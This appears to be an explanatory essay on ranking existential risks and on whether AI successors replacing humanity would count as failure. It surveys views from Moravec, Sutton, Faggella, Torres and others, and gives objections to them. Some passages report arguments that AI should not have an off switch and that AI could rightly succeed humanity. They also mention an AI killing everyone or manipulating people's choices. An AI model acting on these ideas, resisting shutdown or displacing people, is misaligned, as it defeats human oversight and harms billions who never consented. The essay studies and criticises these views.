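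Bostrom objects that this cure implies a philosopher should be almost certain, without looking through a telescope, that the universe contains as many observers as any remotely plausible theory allows. Others reject the argument at an earlier step, because nobody picked people at random from all of history, and because the result changes if the group includes Neanderthals or future machines. Philosophers disagree about which step is wrong. In any case, the argument raises the odds of an early end by the same factor whatever the cause, so it does not help compare hazards.

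### Why the likeliest hazard may not be the best target

A government or charity comparing risks usually starts with expected loss, the probability of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be. On the tournament experts' figures, an 8 per cent chance that nuclear war kills at least a tenth of humanity gives an expected toll of at least 66 million people at today's population. A 1 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen causes extinction gives about 82 million. The two expected tolls are fairly close if only people alive now count, but extinction is much worse if the loss of future generations counts as well.

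Expected loss measures the size of a problem, but spending is worthwhile only if it reduces that loss. Ord therefore says that not everyone should work on the most likely risks. He says people should also consider how much progress they could make and whether others are neglecting the problem, and that an individual's abilities can change the value of working on a risk by a factor of ten or more. He favours a range of projects that leans towards the most important risks. Differences in ability cannot make up for the largest differences in probability, though, since he thinks exploding stars are about a billion times less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than AI or engineered pandemics.

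The example below uses invented figures for two hazards that would both cause extinction.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction this century | 5% | 0.5% |
| Current spending each year | $5 billion | $10 million |
| Share of the risk that an extra $100 million would remove | 0.1% | 4% |
| Fall in the chance of extinction | 0.005 percentage points | 0.02 percentage points |

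Hazard A is ten times as likely as hazard B, but the extra money does four times as much good against B. This is because people working on A have already paid for the cheapest improvements, while nobody has yet tried the obvious ones for B. A would become the better target if the same money could remove more than 0.4 per cent of its risk. The choice depends on the third row as much as on the first, but surveys almost never cover the third.

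Cremer and Kemp object to relying on expected value when both the probability and the value are so uncertain. They cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity stayed on Earth. By that estimate, reducing extinction risk by one in a trillion would save an expected 10,000 lives. No one can measure a change that small, so someone could make almost any project look better than saving people today by inventing a slightly larger number. They also warn of "response risk", the possibility that a response to one danger creates another.

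Their objection is strongest against claims about tiny changes in probability and weaker against comparisons between hazards of similar severity, because the number of future lives then cancels out. In the example, B remains the better target whether extinction would mean the loss of 8 billion lives or 10¹⁶.

### When one hazard changes another

Cremer and Kemp also complain that researchers often assess threats one at a time. Even when hazards have no causal connection, work to reduce one is worth slightly more if work on the others is succeeding. If two such hazards each carry a 10 per cent risk, humanity has an 81 per cent chance of surviving both. Removing one raises this by 9 percentage points, to 90 per cent, and removing the other afterwards raises it by 10.

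The effect is larger if one hazard makes another more or less likely. Suppose that AI and engineered pathogens each carry a 3 per cent risk of extinction this century, for a total of about 5.9 per cent. If AI helps people design pathogens and doubles the second risk, the total rises to about 8.8 per cent. If AI instead helps laboratories detect outbreaks early and halves that risk, the total falls to about 4.5 per cent. A policy on AI would then also affect the risk from pathogens, and a ranking that listed the two separately would not show this.

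Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about how much of the risk to attribute to AI. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert thinks AI accounts for about two-thirds of the risk that a tenth of humanity will die this century, compared with roughly 30 per cent if progress is slow. Those who gave high shares argued that AI would play some part in almost any future catastrophe. Others thought that pandemics and nuclear war would remain serious dangers even without AI. One estimate could therefore count an AI-designed virus as an AI risk while another counts it as a biological risk, but cleaner indoor air would protect people from the virus however it is classified.

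## If successors replace human beings, has the transition failed?

A ranking by the chance of extinction counts every extinction the same, even though some might leave other intelligent beings behind. Similarly, a mother can die in a birth that her child survives. If humanity is the mother and AI is the child, we can't tell from the breech-birth metaphor whether such a birth has failed.

The usual definitions don't settle whether replacement counts as failure, since Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers any intelligent life that began on Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. Two people can therefore agree that humanity must avoid extinction but disagree about whether a future of machines would be good.

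### The case for welcoming successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out the classic version of the successor idea in *Mind Children* (1988). The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* quotes his prediction that humanity will be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". The machines would be humanity's children because they would inherit human knowledge, though not human genes. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, a critical account, Moravec thinks people should welcome this new phase of life.

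The British scientist James Lovelock described a gentler transition in *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings to design themselves, think far faster than people and take over the work of understanding the universe. He did not expect a war with humans, because the new beings would also need a cool planet, and living things help keep Earth cool. He thought humans might survive, but their successors would regard them much as people regard plants.

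Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks succession is inevitable and that people should not resist it. He objects to the assumption that humans must always be able to switch AI off. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he says that parents would not want an off button for a child. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

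Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised a symposium in New York in September 2025 about a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes his argument that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity carries it for now. If AI could carry consciousness much further, and have experiences better than any we can imagine, Faggella thinks people should consider letting it do so. By the same reasoning, an AI that felt nothing would not be a worthy successor, however clever it was.

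Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, make a more modest case. They want to preserve humanity, but if a slow disaster made extinction likely, they propose building artificial heirs to save some of what is valuable about humanity. The heirs should at least be sentient or rational. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might count as a "super-successor", because humans had created and educated it. That suggestion goes well beyond the rest of their case, in which the heirs survive a disaster they did not cause, such as a plague.

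### Humanity as midwife

Some futurists, including Lovelock and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, give succession a cosmic purpose. They think the universe tends to fill with intelligence, and that humans serve this purpose by creating a better-equipped form of it. On this view, humanity can disappear once its successors exist.

The midwife idea resembles some modern Christian thought. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described humanity as evolution becoming conscious of itself, and the theologians Karl Rahner and Dumitru Stăniloae believed that matter is disposed to develop towards spirit. But according to a theological critique, the likeness is superficial because these thinkers give humanity a very different role. Christians believe that God became a human being, which makes it hard to see humanity as a disposable stage in the universe's development. They also believe that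 people matter for their relationship with God as well as for what they produce.

That part of the critique will persuade only those who share its beliefs, but its other objection does not depend on faith. Nobody has shown that the universe is fundamentally made of information, or that it favours greater intelligence. Natural selection does not favour intelligence as such, and bacteria have flourished for more than three billion years without brains. Even if intelligence did tend to increase, people would have no obligation to help it replace them. The New Atlantis cites Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters consider the possibility that machines are the next stage of evolution and destroy most of their machines.

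### Transformation instead of replacement

Transhumanists instead want people to use technology to overcome ageing, disease and the limits of human intelligence, perhaps eventually by merging with AI or copying their minds into computers. In FUTURES Podcast's *Future Superhuman w/ Elise Bohan* (2022), the historian Elise Bohan says she shares the movement's core ideals but does not support all of its projects. She thinks humanity cannot keep its nuclear weapons and new biotechnology for centuries without disaster, and needs greater intelligence to manage them. "The only way out is through," she says, though this conclusion makes her uncomfortable and she rejects the label "accelerationist".

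Bohan doesn't promise that today's people will survive the transition. She finds it implausible that you could add vastly more intelligence to your mind, connect it to a machine and "still be you". She compares the change to growing up, since her five-year-old self no longer exists in any full sense. The New Atlantis raises the same difficulty with Kurzweil's claim that "we will be software", since he can say "we" only if the people who begin the process still exist at the end.

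Mind uploading illustrates the problem. Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain without harming it and starts a perfect copy. From that moment, she and the copy have different experiences. If somebody then kills her, the copy's survival does not mean that she survived. Moravec would disagree, because he thinks a person is a pattern and "the rest is jelly", so preserving the pattern preserves the person. But under this theory, she and the copy have equally good claims to be the same woman, and she might reasonably refuse to die even if the copy would live on.

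Gradual change is less troubling. A child becomes an adult without anyone dying, and a person who accepted a series of small improvements might likewise remain the same person, even if the result looked very strange to people today. This is the strongest reason to distinguish transformation from replacement. People can consent to each step, stop when they have had enough, and leave others free to remain as they are.

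Sam Altman made a similar distinction in 2017, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. He wrote that humanity could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or find a successful way to merge with it. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reports that Elon Musk had used the phrase in August 2014, when he hoped that humans were not merely the bootloader. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for a bootloader. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) reports that he still has concerns about AI safety. His post does not say that humans should die out, though several readers took it that way.

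### Do both hopes end in extinction?

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the distinction between transformation and replacement hides a danger common to both. Some people welcome AI successors and others hope to become posthuman themselves, but both groups expect beings other than *Homo sapiens* to run the world. Torres thinks *Homo sapiens* would then be useless to those beings and take up resources they could use elsewhere, so it would soon disappear, whether or not anyone had planned this. Torres therefore calls both hopes "pro-extinctionist".

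People who hold what Torres calls the coexistence view want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans. Torres considers this implausible, but the argument has a gap, because having no use for humans would not be enough to make posthumans kill them. People protect pandas and care for relatives who will never work again. Leaving the Earth to humans would also take little from a spacefaring civilisation, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Posthumans who had begun as humans, or AI systems that people had successfully trained to care about humans, might gladly give that up.

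Coexistence would still depend on the successors' goodwill lasting for ever, since ordinary humans could no longer defend themselves. Torres is right that supporters of coexistence should explain what would guarantee this. But a person who wants longer lives and stronger minds may be careless about the foreseeable danger of extinction without favouring it. Torres accepts that Amodei, for example, would probably never say publicly that biological humans should die out, and Altman has more recently written that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

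Humans might also survive but no longer rule. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) describes a plan called *AI 2040*, in which people willingly hand power to AI systems they trust. Its supporters see a good future for humans, while critics see disempowerment. The writer Scott Alexander, who helped to set out the plan, replies that banning smarter-than-human AI for ever would leave humanity in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Here the adolescence image includes the assumption that a species which declines to build its superiors has failed to grow up. A society could instead regard knowing when to stop as a sign of maturity.

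### The case against handing over

Living people have the most obvious claim, because more than eight billion of them would lose their lives, homes or freedom in a violent succession, and hardly any have agreed to it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that Sutton and others who think like him are "playing dice with humanity's future". Torres writes that almost all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital beings. The figure is rhetorical, but most people would almost certainly refuse if asked.

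Sutton's comparison with children does not overcome this objection. Parents expect their children to outlive them, but they don't consent to their children killing them, and the police will restrain a grown child who tries. An AI's moral claims could be a reason not to mistreat it or switch it off for convenience, but they would give it no right to take anyone else's life.

A second objection is that people can value humanity in particular. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" for wanting to keep digital minds from taking over, as though preferring humans were a prejudice like racism. Vox answers that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". On this view, people may resist being replaced without having to prove that they are the best beings in the universe. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler similarly argues that valuing something normally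 involves wanting it to continue. Someone who loves a language, a kind of music or a family celebration would not normally feel compensated if something equally good replaced it.

This attachment gives people a reason to preserve humanity, but not a reason to torture a conscious machine or prevent every other kind of mind from existing. That reason is weaker if humanity is about to die out anyway, which is the case Lavazza and Vilaça discuss.

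The third objection is that successors might have no experiences or might lead terrible lives. Scientists have no agreed test for machine consciousness. A language model's claim to have feelings is poor evidence that it does, because the model learned from the writing of people who have feelings. The New Atlantis adds that love and curiosity are human characteristics, so nobody can assume that a very different being would share them. It compares people imagining their successors to a lemur-like ancestor trying to imagine a good human life.

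Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI successor has a 40 per cent chance of being conscious and, if it is conscious, a 75 per cent chance of having a life worth living. The chance of a good outcome is then 30 per cent, with a 10 per cent chance of suffering on an enormous scale and a 60 per cent chance of a universe filled with machines that experience nothing. Even someone who shares Faggella's values should want better odds before doing anything irreversible. Spending a century researching what successors feel would not make them less worth having, if they are worth having at all.

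*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why such ideas spread, suggests that they can relieve the discomfort of people who build a technology they know to be dangerous. If replacement would be good, the builders have less to feel guilty about. This may explain some of the appeal, but a belief that people hold because it comforts them can still be true, so this explanation cannot replace the other objections.

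### What would make extinction bad?

The dispute over successors depends on how much worse human extinction would be than a catastrophe that leaves some survivors. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

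With today's population of 8.2 billion, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and the second would kill 82 million more. If only the deaths matter, the second war is about 1 per cent worse. Parfit bases his answer on the people who would never live. Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years at a steady population, 500 trillion more people could be born, about 60,000 times as many as are alive now. The survivors of the first war might still make such a future possible, but nobody would survive the second.

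People's judgements of extinction change with the future they imagine. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the American public, and fewer than a quarter agreed with him. About half agreed when asked to think about the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters agreed when told that the survivors would have a very good future. Many people may therefore judge extinction mainly by its victims until something draws their attention to the future. The study cannot show which judgement is correct.

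On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a version based on what people could reasonably reject. She argues that nobody would have grounds to object to a principle that allowed extinction without harming anybody against their will, because people who never exist cannot complain. Extinction could still be very bad on this view, since killing everyone would be the largest mass murder possible. The last generation might also suffer in ways that victims of other disasters do not, because they would know that nobody would carry on what they cared about. Mary Shelley described this despair in her 1826 novel *The Last Man*.

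On a further-loss view, the empty future is bad as well. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime, even though celibacy harms nobody. Philosophers who agree that something further is lost disagree about what it is, and their answers determine whether a successor could make up for it:

| What is lost | What a successor would need |
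|---|---|
| Future happiness | Consciousness and a life worth living |
| Unfinished work, such as a complete science | The ability to finish it, perhaps without any feelings |
| Moral responsibility | The ability to act for moral reasons |
| Human art, languages and customs | A wish to keep them alive, as well as a record of them |
| The memory of people who have died | An interest in remembering them |

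An unconscious AI could complete physics and preserve every painting in the Louvre without replacing any of the lost happiness. A blissful AI that cared nothing for human history could replace that happiness without doing either. People who disagree about whether AI would be a worthy heir may simply be thinking of different losses.

Some people hold the minority view that a world without people would be better. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. He hopes people will choose to have no children, and he does not support killing anyone.

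### Three ways to disappear

These views differ greatly on three possible extinctions. In the first, all humans die and nothing follows. In the second, all humans die but conscious successors flourish. In the third, people freely have fewer children until no one is left.

| What matters | Death, and nothing follows | Death, and successors flourish | Dwindling by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the suffering and deaths | Terrible | Equally terrible | Not bad, apart from hardship in the last generations |
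| Lost happiness too | Very much worse than the deaths alone | The successors could make up for the lost future, or more | Very bad, even if no one suffers |
| Lost human traditions too | Worse than the deaths alone | Still a great loss, unless the successors keep the traditions | A great loss, though people may have a right to choose it |
| An end to human suffering (Benatar) | The killing is terrible, but the emptiness afterwards is an improvement | The killing is terrible, and the successors can suffer in turn | The best outcome |

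The middle column is hardest for people who care only about total happiness. On their view, killing everybody to make room for successors could be an improvement if the successors were numerous and happy enough. Most people will take this as evidence against the view. Its defenders usually answer that they also recognise duties not to kill, or that such a plan would be far too likely to go wrong in practice. Defenders who give the first reply accept that morality involves more than total happiness. The second reply doesn't address the case where the successors are certain to flourish.

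The last column poses a difficulty for the equivalence view, which implies that nothing important would be lost if humanity ended painlessly. Many people find that hard to believe. People who mourn the disappearance of a language, for example, do not usually think that its last speakers suffered more than other people. But the case is complicated, because millions of couples can each decide not to have children without anyone choosing extinction. If an AI manipulated them into those decisions, the case would also lack the consent that makes it harmless.

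Decline would at least be slow. If each generation were half the size of the one before, today's population would take 23 generations, or nearly 700 years, to fall below a thousand. People could change their minds for most of that time, which they could not do in either violent case.

### How values change the ranking

An AI that killed everyone might leave a successor to continue human history, unlike an engineered plague. The table below applies three sets of values to the expert estimates from the forecasting tournament. The first column of results gives expected deaths, based on the experts' estimated probabilities of extinction and of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. It assumes that any disaster short of extinction kills exactly a tenth, so the totals are low and rough. The other columns compare the loss of the long-term future, with the loss from pathogens set at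 1.

| Hazard | Only deaths matter | The lost future matters, and AI leaves no worthwhile successor | The lost future matters, and AI successors make up for three-quarters of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 320 million | 3 | 0.75 |
| Engineered pathogens | 98 million | 1 | 1 |
| Nuclear war | 106 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Nuclear war ranks slightly above pathogens if only deaths matter, but well below them if the future matters too. AI ranks first in both cases, and would lose that place only if successors made up for more than two-thirds of the lost future. On the superforecasters' estimates, pathogens would rank above AI only if successors made up for more than 97 per cent of it.

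That condition is hard to meet. With the invented odds given earlier, a 30 per cent chance of good successors and a 10 per cent chance of equally bad ones, the expected benefit would offset only a fifth of the loss, so AI would still rank far above pathogens. There is also little reason to expect much good from an AI that killed everyone against its makers' wishes, since they would have failed to give it the values they intended. So even someone who would welcome Faggella's worthy successor has good reason to fear an AI that is built carelessly.

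For someone who cares about the long-term future, an AI catastrophe could be worse than a plague. After a plague, the Earth might stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for another intelligent species to evolve. An unconscious AI that used up the planet and spread to other stars could prevent that and much of the life that might have arisen elsewhere.

Values also determine which outcomes count as threats. Sidgwick would see a permanent fall in birth rates as a grave threat, while Finneron-Burns might not see it as a threat at all. Torres would include an outcome that many AI developers would call success, in which an aligned superintelligence lets people turn themselves into posthumans and ordinary humans disappear soon afterwards.
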